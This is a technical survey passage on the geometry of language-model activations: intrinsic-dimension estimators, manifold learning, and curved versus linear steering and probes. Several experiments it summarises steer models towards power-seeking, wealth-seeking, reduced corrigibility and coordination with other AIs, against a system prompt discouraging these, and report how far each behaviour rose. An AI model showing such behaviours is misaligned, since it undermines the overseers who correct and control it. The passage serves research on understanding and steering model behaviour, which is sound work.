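Noise has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. One random number determines each point on the spiral before the noise is added, but the closest neighbours are so near each other that their distances mostly reflect the noise, which fills all three dimensions. Facco and colleagues suggest repeating the estimate on random subsets. Removing points increases the distances between neighbours, so if the noise is small, the estimate levels off at the dimension of the underlying shape. For a plane with slight noise in 20 other directions, it levelled off at 2 with about 1,000 points. This check works poorly on 250 activations, since two halvings leave about 60 points. Gride keeps all the points and increases k instead, which makes the levelling-off easier to see. If the estimate never levels off, the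 dimension depends on the scale, and a report needs to state both.

Duplicate prompts give identical activations, so r₁ is zero and μ is undefined. Near-duplicates are more dangerous because the calculation still gives an estimate, but one that is too low. Suppose we add a pair of points to the five-point example, and the next nearest point to each is 50 times as far away as its partner. Each has a ratio of 50, whose logarithm is 3.9, and the estimate falls from 2.9 to 0.7. Such pairs are likely in steering datasets, because questions written from a template often differ by a single name or number. Leaving out the largest tenth of the ratios helps only if near-duplicates make up less than a tenth of the points.

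TwoNN can handle some variation in density because it needs the density to be constant only as far as each point's second neighbour. The heavy-tailed cloud in the table fails that condition at its edge, where a point's first neighbour may be close and its second far away. A cloud that mixes dimensions is harder to deal with. If half the points lie on a surface and half in a 20-dimensional blob, the pooled estimate is 1/(0.5/2 + 0.5/20) ≈ 3.6, which is not the dimension of either half.

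Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that a sufficiently twisted one-dimensional curve can pass through every point of any finite dataset. Only the distribution the points were drawn from has an intrinsic dimension, and estimating it requires assuming that the underlying shape does not bend too sharply between samples. Binnie and colleagues also found that settings tuned to benchmark shapes often overfit them, which is a reason not to rely on one estimator with one setting.

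### Intrinsic dimension across layers

Researchers have mostly applied these estimators to activations from varied inputs, layer by layer. In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to the activations of several image-recognition networks for 3,500 images. The dimension rose in the early layers and then fell to its lowest value at the output. Doimo repeated the analysis with 90,000 images in ResNet152 and found the peak at layer 34 of about 150. A fall towards the output makes sense for a classifier, which has to discard differences between images of the same class. In Image GPT, a network trained to generate images, the dimension peaked twice, and images of the same class were closest together in the dip between the peaks.

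Valeriani and colleagues (2023) studied transformers for images and proteins and did a preliminary analysis of one language model. They also found an early peak in intrinsic dimension, followed by a dip and a less consistent second peak. They found that the most meaningful representations were in the dip.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, reached a different conclusion for language. They used Gride to estimate the dimension of last-token activations, each with 4,096 numbers, in five models, using sets of 10,000 passages of 20 tokens. The estimates were again of the order of 10. The dimension peaked between about layers 6 and 20 in four models, and between layers 17 and 23 in the fifth. The peak grew during training and was much weaker when the words in the passages were shuffled, so it reflects something the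 models learned about language.

Around the peak, the activations lost superficial information such as passage length, while classifiers trained to detect scrambled word order or an out-of-place word reached their best accuracy. Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method may partly explain their disagreement with Valeriani and colleagues, since the earlier study averaged the activations of all tokens and used nearest-neighbour classifiers to look for meaning. They also found that models with an earlier peak tended to predict text better (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's onset and prediction error), though this is based on 15 combinations of model and text collection.

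*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers of six models. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, found that it decreased through the layers of BERT and a small DeepSeek model. Hadfield's measure uses the variances of the whole point cloud rather than distances between neighbours, so the two results need not conflict.

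### Estimates for single concepts

These profiles describe clouds that mix many concepts, and estimates for one concept at a time are rare. The closest are for grammatical constructions. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, ran TwoNN on sets of sentences that share a construction, in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They paired each construction with a simpler one that uses nearly the same words:

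- Sentences that nest clauses with "that" had a higher dimension than sentences that join the same clauses with "and". The difference usually appeared just before or during the peak for ordinary text and lasted through the later layers.
- Sentences with a clause in the middle ("The potters that the politicians advised were waiting") had a higher dimension than sentences with the clause at the end, but only up to the peak. In four models the order then reversed.
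- Sentences with an ambiguous clause tended to have a slightly higher dimension than unambiguous ones.

Baroni and colleagues attribute the reversal to their choice of token. When the clause comes at the end, the last token lies inside it, so the estimate partly reflects where in the sentence they measured. Longer sentences also tended to have a higher dimension, and the set of ambiguous sentences may have had a low dimension because it contained fewer examples. The matched pairs control for most of these effects, so the differences are more trustworthy than the values themselves. A comparison between honesty and corrigibility, for example, would lack this control if the two datasets used prompts of different lengths.

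*Less is More* (2025) estimates the dimension around individual tokens and compares it before and after fine-tuning. Bhattarai and Alhanai apply TwoNN to the displacement cloud of each steering dataset to see whether the estimated dimension correlates with steerability. Variation between prompts is less likely to dominate an estimate made on that cloud.

### Whether token embeddings form a manifold

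All these methods assume that the points lie on or near a manifold, a shape that looks flat at close range and has the same dimension everywhere. TwoNN returns a number even when this assumption is false. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the assumption in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, using the vectors that four language models look up for each token before the first layer.

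For each token, Robinson and colleagues counted how many others lay within a radius r and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a d-dimensional manifold, the count grows like r^d, so the plot is a straight line with slope d until the radius is large enough for curvature to matter. A significant change of slope below that radius is evidence against a manifold. They also tested a looser model, called a fibre bundle, which allows the slope to decrease as the radius grows but not to increase. The slope would decrease for a thick cable, which looks three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away.

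| Model | Tokens | Reject a manifold | Reject a fibre bundle (small, large radius) | Middle half of dimensions, small radius | Middle half of dimensions, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12, 7 | 20 to 531 | 8 to 32 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0, 1 | 4,096 | 8 to 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1, 2 | 9 to 220 | 5 to 9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0, 0 | 2 to 235 | 2 to 145 |

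The tests reject a manifold at only about one token in a thousand. Because a manifold must be regular everywhere, these rejections are enough to reject a manifold for the vocabulary as a whole, but they do not show that most tokens are irregular. Passing the tests also does not show that a token's surroundings are regular. The tokens that fail are mostly word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a manifold with very sharp curvature could also cause these rejections, because they had to estimate by eye the radius below which the tests are valid.

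The spread of local dimensions is a stronger argument against using a single number. In GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens have a small-radius dimension of 20 or less, and another quarter have 531 or more. Some of this spread must be estimation error, and Llemma's 4,096 is the full width of its vectors, which suggests that the estimate hit a ceiling rather than measuring the dimension. But the dimensions also depend on the radius, and GPT-2's median falls from 389 at the smaller radius to 14 at the larger one. A single number for the whole vocabulary would therefore depend on which tokens and which radius contribute most.

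These results concern a fixed table of vectors, not the activations that a concept produces in later layers. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the table persist in the output of almost any transformer. But the theorem concerns the model's outputs over many successive tokens, so it does not establish that a concept region at one layer is irregular. A researcher can check whether the region is irregular by plotting the local dimension estimates for the concept's activations at several scales. A single dimension is a fair summary if the estimates cluster around one value, but if they form two groups, the region may consist of parts with different dimensions.

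### High dimension and the linear tools

The synthetic data of Bhattarai and Alhanai provides a way to see when dimension matters to a probe or steering vector. They construct each activation as

x = αv₀ + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + …

where v₀ is the concept direction, the other vectors represent unrelated features, and only k of those features are active at a time. Suppose α is 1 with the concept and −1 without it, and v₀ is perpendicular to every other vector. The part of x along v₀ is then exactly 1 or −1, so a probe that reads this direction makes no errors. Adding 2v₀ turns any activation without the concept into one with it. The other features can fill ten dimensions or a thousand without affecting either result. Variation perpendicular to the concept direction raises the dimension but does not blur the concept.

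Real features are rarely exactly perpendicular. If each overlaps with v₀ by at most ε and the active β's are independent with standard deviation 1, the unrelated features add noise along v₀ with a standard deviation of at most ε√k. With ε = 0.05, that is at most 0.16 for ten active features, which is negligible compared with the gap of 2 between the classes. For 400 active features it can reach 1, and a probe that uses only v₀ would then misclassify about 16% of activations. Tilting the probe away from the interfering features can recover some of the lost accuracy. Variation along the probe's direction causes these errors, and one can measure it without estimating the dimension.

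High dimension can also make a steering vector harder to estimate. If displacements vary randomly around a true shift, the squared error of their mean is about their total variance divided by the number of pairs. Take a true shift of length 1, 250 pairs, and noise with standard deviation 0.5 in each direction:

| Noisy directions | Total variance | Error of the mean | Cosine with the true shift |
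|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 1.0 | 0.71 |

The error is much larger for the second vector, but only because the total variance is 100 times larger. If the same total variance of 2.5 were spread over 1,000 directions, the error would still be 0.1. Here too, a simpler statistic has the relevant information, and more pairs would reduce the error.

For probes, extra flat directions can help. On the curve with 100 coordinates, some hyperplane can separate any two sets of arcs as long as the label changes no more than 100 times around the curve, whereas on an ordinary circle, which fits in a plane, a hyperplane can handle only two changes. Results on manifold capacity, which measures how many labelled clouds a hyperplane can separate, instead link low dimension to easier separation. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, which fit neither pattern neatly, linear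 classifiers for sentiment and toxicity reached their full accuracy during the high-dimensional phase and kept it in later layers as the dimension fell.

A low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee success either. The seven displacements for "one day later" lie on a ring, which has an intrinsic dimension of one, but their mean is zero.

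## Curved regions: manifold learning, geodesic distance and steering along a curve

Straight-line steering works best when the line between two activations passes through activations that the model normally produces. If the region is curved, the line usually leaves it, so the geodesic distance (the length of the shortest path that stays inside the region) is greater than the straight-line distance. The ratio of the two distances measures how much the region bends between the points.

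On a semicircle of radius 1, the two ends are 2 apart in a straight line and π apart along the curve, so the ratio is π/2 ≈ 1.57. The midpoint of the straight path is the circle's centre, a full radius from the nearest point of the region. For two points separated by an angle θ, the ratio is

(θ/2) / sin(θ/2)

The ratio of arc length to straight-line distance is only 1.05 for points 60 degrees apart and 1.11 for points 90 degrees apart. Its average over random pairs of points on the semicircle is about 1.08, because most pairs are much closer together than the two ends. An average near 1 can therefore hide a much larger ratio between opposite ends, and steering may need to move an activation between those ends.

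Persistent homology can miss this bending, because a semicircle has the same Betti numbers as a straight segment. Strong bending can also produce a misleading H1 bar. An arc covering 300 degrees of a unit circle has no loop, but its ends are only 1 apart, so straight-line distances give a bar from 1 to about 1.73. The bar disappears with geodesic distances.

### Why a concept region might curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* relates cosine similarity to distance along a curve. Suppose that all activations have length 1 and that the cosine between the activations for two values s and t, such as two ages, is a smooth function of s − t. For nearby values, the cosine is then about 1 − c²(s − t)²/2 for some constant c. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so a short step has length about c·|s − t|. Adding up short steps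 gives a length of c·|s − t| along the curve, even when s and t are far apart.

The straight-line distance cannot keep growing in this way, because two unit vectors at right angles are only √2 apart. If c is 0.2 per year, two ages 60 years apart are 12 apart along the curve but, unless their cosine is negative, at most 1.41 apart in a straight line. The distance along the curve is proportional to the difference in age, while the straight-line distance is a poor measure of it.

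*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a curve that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to break lines at the right place in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters since the last line break as a position on a rippled curve in a few dimensions. Attention heads rotate this curve so that the model can compare the count with the line width. The ripples are a compromise between a straight line, which would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, and a separate direction for each count, which would take up too many dimensions.

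### What manifold-learning methods compute

Manifold-learning methods compute a few coordinates to describe a cloud of points lying near a curved shape. They differ in which properties of the cloud they preserve.

Isomap preserves geodesic distances. It links each point to its nearest neighbours and finds the shortest route along these links between every pair of points. It then chooses coordinates whose straight-line distances match the route lengths as closely as possible. Points from the semicircle end up on a segment of length about π. One wrong link, such as one joining the ends of the 300-degree arc, can spoil the result.

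t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods. It converts the distance between points i and j into a similarity proportional to

exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

and adjusts σᵢ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points, usually in two dimensions, so that similarities in the picture match the original ones. The penalty is large when neighbours end up apart and small when distant points end up close together. UMAP has a similar aim. It builds a weighted graph of nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together and pushes random pairs apart.

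Kernel PCA runs ordinary PCA after adding coordinates calculated from the original ones. A kernel function gives the dot product of two points in the enlarged space without computing the extra coordinates. For points in a plane, the kernel (x·y + 1)² adds the squares x₁² and x₂² and the product x₁x₂. The parabola x₂ = x₁² is curved in the plane but lies in a flat subspace of the enlarged space, because x₁² is now a coordinate. A straight step in the enlarged space can therefore correspond to a curved path in the original one.

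Mapper produces a graph instead of coordinates. The researcher chooses a function that assigns a number to each point, then divides the function's range into overlapping intervals. Mapper clusters the points in each interval separately, draws a node for each cluster, and links two nodes if their clusters share points. For example, if the points lie on a circle and the researcher divides their heights into three intervals, the top and bottom intervals each contain one cluster and the middle interval contains two. The four nodes form a loop. Changing the function, overlap or clustering rule can change the graph.

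To steer an activation, the method must also map it to the learned coordinates, change those coordinates, and map them back to an activation.

| Method | Mainly preserves | Places a new activation | Maps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomap | Geodesic distances | Approximately, through its neighbours | No built-in way |
| t-SNE | Neighbourhoods | Not without a new optimisation | No |
| UMAP | Neighbourhoods | Approximately | Roughly |
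| Kernel PCA | Variation in the enlarged space | Yes, by a formula | Approximately |
| Mapper | Connections between clusters | No coordinates | No |

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) chose kernel PCA for these reasons. They rule out both t-SNE and UMAP, although UMAP's standard software can add new points and estimate an inverse. Their other objection, which is harder to avoid, is that methods built on local neighbourhoods need a lot of data in high dimensions.

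Kernel PCA's inverse is only approximate because most positions in the enlarged space correspond to no activation. In the parabola example, no point in the plane has x₁ = 1 and x₁² = 3. The method therefore uses a nearby position that corresponds to an activation.

### Why a plot is weak evidence of topology

t-SNE and UMAP can show clusters and loops that the cloud doesn't have, and can hide ones that it does. The formula for t-SNE shows why the width of a gap in the picture means little. If σ is 1, two points 10 apart have a similarity proportional to e⁻⁵⁰, and two points 100 apart have one proportional to e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. Both are effectively zero, so clusters separated by either gap can look the same. When each point has few neighbours, chance variations in density can also split an unbroken cloud into clumps. UMAP gives full strength to the link between a point and its nearest neighbour however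 far apart they are, so an isolated outlier can appear to belong to a cluster.

Loops in a layout are just as unreliable. Suppose 1,000 points form a ring, each linked to five neighbours on either side, which makes 5,000 linked pairs. Cutting the ring in one place separates only 15 of those pairs, so a layout that shows the ring as an open curve is barely penalised. The two ends of a long open curve can also easily land side by side and look like a loop. No flat picture can show a hollow sphere or a torus without tearing it or making parts overlap. A suspected loop or gap should therefore appear as a bar in a barcode computed from the original activations, and the same analysis on Gaussian data with matching covariance should rarely produce a bar as long.

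The HOLE tool of Athreya and Rosen separates these two jobs. It positions the points by their first two principal components, because t-SNE and UMAP layouts change from run to run. It then outlines the connected components computed from the full-dimensional distances. Other views show how components merge as the scale rises. Athreya and Rosen applied these views to an image classifier, using 200 test images from ten classes. At layer 9 the classes quickly merged into one component, while at layer 11 they stayed separate over a longer range of scales.

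HOLE uses the class labels to choose which scale to display, so some agreement between components and classes is built in. Its score is 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity. Purity is the share of points whose label matches the majority in their component, and homogeneity is the share that lie in the largest piece of their own class. At scale zero, each of the 200 points is its own component, so purity is 1, homogeneity is 0.05 and the score is 0.715. A score is therefore informative only if it is well above 0.715.

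TopoAct, which Athreya and Rosen consider the closest tool to theirs, applies Mapper to the activations of one layer and displays the branches and loops of the resulting graph. Both tools help researchers find patterns worth testing, but they don't test whether a loop is real or whether the model uses it.

### Measuring curvature with autoencoders

Raval and colleagues measured curvature with variational autoencoders. Each has an encoder that compresses an activation into a short code and a decoder that turns the code back into an activation. If J is the matrix of the decoder's rates of change at a given code, a small change dz in the code moves the decoded activation by J·dz, which has length

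√(dzᵀ JᵀJ dz)

The length of a path in activation space is the sum of these lengths, and the geodesic distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path between them. Raval and colleagues averaged JᵀJ over several autoencoders, which lengthens paths through areas where the decoders are uncertain. For each of four concepts (self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility), they sampled 500 pairs of activations and divided each pair's geodesic distance by a straight-line distance. Many ratios were well above 1, and their distribution differed between concepts. They conclude that activation spaces are not linear.

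The ratios don't establish this, because their denominator is the distance between the two codes instead of between the two activations. A decoder that multiplied every code by 10 would give a ratio of 10 for every pair, even on a flat region. Training also pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution whatever the size of the activations, so doubling every activation would roughly double the ratio. Differences between concepts may therefore reflect scale as well as curvature. Dividing by the straight-line distance between the decoded activations would fix this.

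The average of JᵀJ at a given code may also be hard to interpret. Raval and colleagues describe autoencoders that are trained independently, each with its own encoder, so the same code may stand for different activations in different autoencoders.

### Curveball steering

Raval and colleagues' steering method, Curveball, does not use the distortion ratio. It has four steps:

1. Fit kernel PCA to activations with and without the concept, usually with a polynomial kernel of degree 2 or 3, and keep 20 components.
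2. In these coordinates, find the unit vector u that points from the mean without the concept to the mean with it.
3. For each new token, compute the coordinates φ(x) of its activation x and add αu.
4. Map the original and the shifted coordinates back to activation space, and add the difference to x.

The steered activation is

x′ = x + φ⁻¹(φ(x) + αu) − φ⁻¹(φ(x))

where φ⁻¹ is the approximate inverse. Using the difference between two reconstructions preserves whatever part of x the 20 components leave out. With a kernel of degree 1, every activation moves by the same vector, as in ordinary steering. With a higher degree, the direction and length of the move depend on x.

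To test the effect of curvature, Raval and colleagues placed two classes on separate patches of a sphere, mapped the sphere into 512 dimensions and added slight noise. They varied the curvature κ from 0.1 to 20 by setting the sphere's radius to 10/κ. Below a curvature of 2, linear steering and Curveball performed about equally. Above about 8, linear steering pushed points far from the data while Curveball remained stable. Across all combinations of curvature and steering strength, Curveball got at least as close to the target class's mean as linear steering did in 72.9% of cases.

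This test favours Curveball for reasons other than curvature. A higher κ also means a smaller sphere, but the range of steering strengths stayed the same, so a given linear step overshot by more. The inverse used here also returns a weighted average of the training points, so Curveball's displacement cannot exceed the width of the training cloud, while the linear displacement grows with α. A fairer test would scale the steps to the size of the sphere and limit both methods to displacements of the same length.

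The tests on language models used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct, with thousands of generated examples per concept. The first four rows of the next table give the largest increase in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points. The last four give the increase in a score out of 100 that another language model assigned to open-ended answers.

| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
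|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in 10 of the 16 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. In Llama, linear steering did better on three of the four tones, by a very large margin on rudeness. Curveball's largest gain was on corrigibility in Phi, a model in which linear steering hardly changed any of the four behaviours. The linear steps may have been too short, because the same α can produce a much longer displacement through the kernel.

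Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to curvature, but their most detailed evidence on real activations concerns step length. In Llama, they compared the length of each Curveball displacement with the distance between the activation and its paired target. The rank correlation was 0.38 to 0.54 for the three behaviours on which Curveball won, and −0.42 for corrigibility, on which it lost. They suggest using this correlation to decide between the two methods. For the four tones, it was close to zero (−0.002 to 0.14) and did not identify the one on which Curveball won. Varying the step length can also help when a region is flat but has several pieces, so the correlation doesn't measure curvature.

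### Kernelized activation steering

In *Kernelized Activation Steering*, Abdullaev and colleagues use a kernel without reducing the dimension, so they don't need an inverse. They give each activation x a score:

S(x) = (average of k(x, b) over target activations b) − (average of k(x, a) over source activations a)

Steering moves x a fixed distance in the direction in which the score rises fastest. If k(x, y) is the ordinary dot product, that direction is the difference of means. Their default is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), where σ is the median distance between reference points. The direction is then proportional to

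(average of k(x, b)·(b − x)) − (average of k(x, a)·(a − x))

Nearby reference points have the most influence, so the direction can change along a curved region. But if all the distances from x are equal, every kernel value is the same, so the x terms cancel and leave the difference of means again. In a high-dimensional cloud with nearly equal distances, the Gaussian kernel would therefore offer little advantage over a single vector.

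The Gaussian score also cannot produce "one day later". Abdullaev and colleagues show that, with enough data, the score is zero everywhere exactly when the source and target distributions are the same. For "one day later", both distributions consist of the same seven days. Only the pairing of sources with targets distinguishes "one day later" from "one day earlier", and the score does not use that pairing.

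Abdullaev and colleagues tested the method in Gemma-2-9B on multiple-choice questions, with a system prompt that discouraged the target behaviour. The table shows the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, over 50 test questions per behaviour.

| Behaviour | No steering | One vector | Curveball | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 8.7% | 39.5% | 27.5% | 40.2% |
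| Corrigibility | 0.05% | 33.8% | 35.1% | 43.5% |
| Hallucination | 24.0% | 44.0% | 26.0% | 55.0% |
| Short-sightedness about rewards | 1.3% | 49.6% | 51.4% | 58.5% |

No method changed the probability by as much as one point on survival instinct or sycophancy. The Gaussian kernel's advantage over a single vector was about nine to eleven points on three behaviours and under one point on coordination. Curveball fell well below the single vector on coordination and hallucination. Too little data may have contributed. Abdullaev and colleagues note that they used 256 activations in their jailbreaking tests of Curveball, whereas Raval and colleagues fitted kernel PCA to 1,500 to 2,000.

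The gains are harder to attribute to an accurate picture of local shape because approximating the Gaussian kernel with only 64 sampled reference points improved some results. The result for corrigibility rose from 43.5% to 51.8% and for coordination from 40.2% to 42.2%, while results for the other two behaviours fell by one and three points. Each version used the layer and strength that worked best for it on validation questions, so some of these differences may come from tuning.

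### Following a curve between known points

When a concept has ordered values, a researcher can average the activations for each value and fit a spline, a smooth curve that passes through the averages in order. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) compared such a curve with a straight path. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched that distribution. As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a curve.

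Sarfati and colleagues then tried to move the model's mean from 300 to 500, without changing the standard deviation, by changing last-layer activations. Moving the activations along a straight path towards the average for 700 shifted the mean but also made the output distribution much wider. Moving them along the spline shifted the mean while keeping the standard deviation much closer to 100.

This failure is surprising at the last layer. Up to a constant, the logarithm of a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

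xμ/σ² − x²/2σ²

which changes linearly with μ when σ is fixed. The logits are a linear function of the last activation after the model rescales it. If the two end distributions were exactly normal and the rescaling had no effect, the halfway point would give a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. The widening must therefore come from the rescaling or from departures from a normal curve, perhaps in the tails. Bending in the cloud of activations does not by itself explain it.

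Linear probes worked despite this curvature. Sarfati and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish nine values of the mean, and its accuracy rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last. But steering with a fixed vector, the difference between two probes' weights, also pushed the outputs off the intended distributions. Changing the direction gradually from one probe to the next worked better, though only for means between about 300 and 500.

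*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* makes the same comparison for weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers fitted one spline to the layer-28 activations and another to the model's output probabilities. They checked how well distances between activations matched distances along the output curve. They also moved the activation along each path in 50 steps and measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve:

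| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, spline path | Straying, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The results for ages fit the cosine-similarity explanation well, since straight-line distance barely tracks the output while distance along the curve tracks it almost perfectly. The most likely answer moved through neighbouring values in order on the spline path but often jumped on the straight path, where outputs strayed 2.8 times as far on average.

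The researchers also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve, without using the activation spline in the search. For weekdays, the activation spline accounted for 77% of the variation in the resulting path, compared with 42% for a straight line. This is better evidence than the forward test, in which one fitted curve scores well by agreeing with another. Between two weekdays, the output curve is interpolated and isn't made up of outputs the model gave.

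The spline is useful when the goal is an intermediate value, such as a mean of 500. Both paths start and end at the same activations, so at full strength they produce the same output. Someone who wants the model to switch from Monday to Thursday gains nothing from passing through Tuesday and Wednesday. The researchers did not test refusal or sycophancy, which have no agreed sequence of values to fit a spline through.

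### When a straight path does as well

A repeat of the four tasks found almost no difference between the spline and the straight line. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and the same kind of straying score, for which lower is better:

| Task | Straight path | Spline path | Learned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
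| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The straight path was slightly better than the spline for months and ages, and slightly worse for letters. The two paths tied on weekdays, but perhaps only because neither steered the model. The model's top token was a weekday at fewer than 5% of the steps on either path, and the target day received only 5% of the probability at the end. The comparison for months and ages is more informative because the target was the top answer at the end of every path, although it received only about 13% of the probability.

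The learned path comes from Oozeer and colleagues' own method, which needs no ordered labels. They train an encoder so that the distance between two codes matches the difference between the model's outputs, and then look for the shortest path as measured by those codes. The learned path steered much more strongly, giving the target 47% of the probability for months and 79% for ages. Its outputs strayed far less on weekdays and months, but more than with either alternative on letters and ages.

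The stronger steering may have little to do with curvature. The straight and spline paths changed the activation in only 64 dimensions, while the learned path replaced all 4,096. When Oozeer and colleagues restricted learned encoders to the same 64 dimensions, all 22 variants they tested on weekdays and months performed like the straight path. Testing a straight path that also replaces all 4,096 dimensions would show how much the curve contributes, but they leave that comparison to future work.

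## When shape stops a linear probe from separating a concept

A curved region causes fewer problems for a probe than for a steering vector, because a probe only needs a separating hyperplane and doesn't have to move activations along the region. For example, linear probes worked well on the bent curve of activations that Sarfati and colleagues studied. An exact condition determines whether a separating hyperplane exists.

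### The convex-hull condition

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them. In the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Every point p in the hull of a₁, …, aₙ is a weighted average of them:

p = λ₁a₁ + … + λₙaₙ, where every λ is at least 0 and the λs add up to 1

Two finite sets are linearly separable if and only if their convex hulls have no point in common. *On the combinatorics of the 2-class classification problem* (2017) gives the formal version.

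Suppose a hyperplane has all of set A on its positive side and all of set B on its negative side. Any weighted average of points in A is also on the positive side, and any weighted average of points in B is on the negative side, so the convex hulls of A and B cannot meet. Conversely, if the hulls do not meet, there is a shortest segment between them. The hyperplane perpendicular to this segment at its midpoint separates the sets. It also has the widest margin of any separating hyperplane, as *A Comparison of the Triangle Algorithm and SMO* (2016) explains.

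The condition can also be used to prove that no hyperplane separates the two sets, by finding a point that is a weighted average of points in one set and also of points in the other. Without such a point, a failed search for a hyperplane does little to show that none exists. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (2026) notes that a separating hyperplane is easy to confirm, but that approximate results make it hard to establish that none exists.

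### Four cases that test topology

A hyperplane can separate two distant rings even though each has a hole, because their convex hulls are discs that don't overlap.

No line can separate a disc of radius 1 from a thin ring of radius 2 centred on it, because the ring's convex hull is the whole disc of radius 2, which contains the smaller disc. If the disc and the ring contain equally many points, the best line classifies about 67% of them correctly. With x² + y² added as a third coordinate, every point of the disc has a height of at most 1 and every point of the ring has a height of 4, so a horizontal plane at height 2.5 separates them. The added coordinate bends the original plane into a bowl without tearing it, so the disc and ring keep their Betti numbers.

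Two interlocking crescents have no holes at all. Let one follow the upper half of the unit circle from (−1, 0) through (0, 1) to (1, 0). Let the other start at (0, 0.5), dip to (1, −0.5) and rise to (2, 0.5). The starting point of the second crescent is a weighted average of points in the first:

(0, 0.5) = ¼(−1, 0) + ¼(1, 0) + ½(0, 1)

The hulls therefore meet, and no line separates the crescents.

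The last case is the days of the week arranged in a circle, with each day as a tight cluster. A line in the circle's plane can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days because they are neighbours, but it cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because the segment from Monday to Wednesday crosses the segment from Tuesday to Thursday. A line can produce only 44 of the 128 possible ways to label the seven days "yes" or "no".

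| Classes | Betti numbers (β0, β1, β2) | Separable? |
|---|---|---|
| Two distant rings | (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) | Yes |
| Disc inside a ring, in the plane | (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) | No |
| The same disc and ring with x² + y² added | (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) | Yes |
| Two interlocking crescents | (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) | No |
| Saturday and Sunday against the other days | (2, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 0) | Yes |
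| Monday and Thursday against the other days | (2, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 0) | No |
| Monday, Wednesday and Friday against the other days | (3, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0) | No |

A hole in a class is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a linear probe to fail. No rule based on Betti numbers alone can predict failure either, because the table contains pairs of classes with the same Betti numbers but opposite results. In real activations, linear probes separated the two kinds of input that Fay and colleagues compared, although the barcodes of the two kinds differed clearly.

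Extra dimensions let a linear probe separate more groups of weekdays. Suppose the activations lie on a closed curve with coordinates cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ and sin 2θ, where θ is the day's angle. A hyperplane in these four dimensions can separate 114 of the 128 possible two-class labellings of the seven days. "Monday, Wednesday and Friday" is one of the remaining 14, because its label changes six times around the week. Adding cos 3θ and sin 3θ makes all 128 separable.

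### The topology of a class through the layers

The expectation that topology should matter for classification comes largely from work by Naitzat and colleagues. In 2020 they trained networks to near-perfect accuracy on artificial data with known topology, such as a class with nine separate pieces or nine pieces with a hole each. The Betti numbers of the class fell rapidly through the early layers, and they concluded that a network works mainly by changing topology. According to the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), they also found that narrow layers appeared to simplify the data faster than wide ones.

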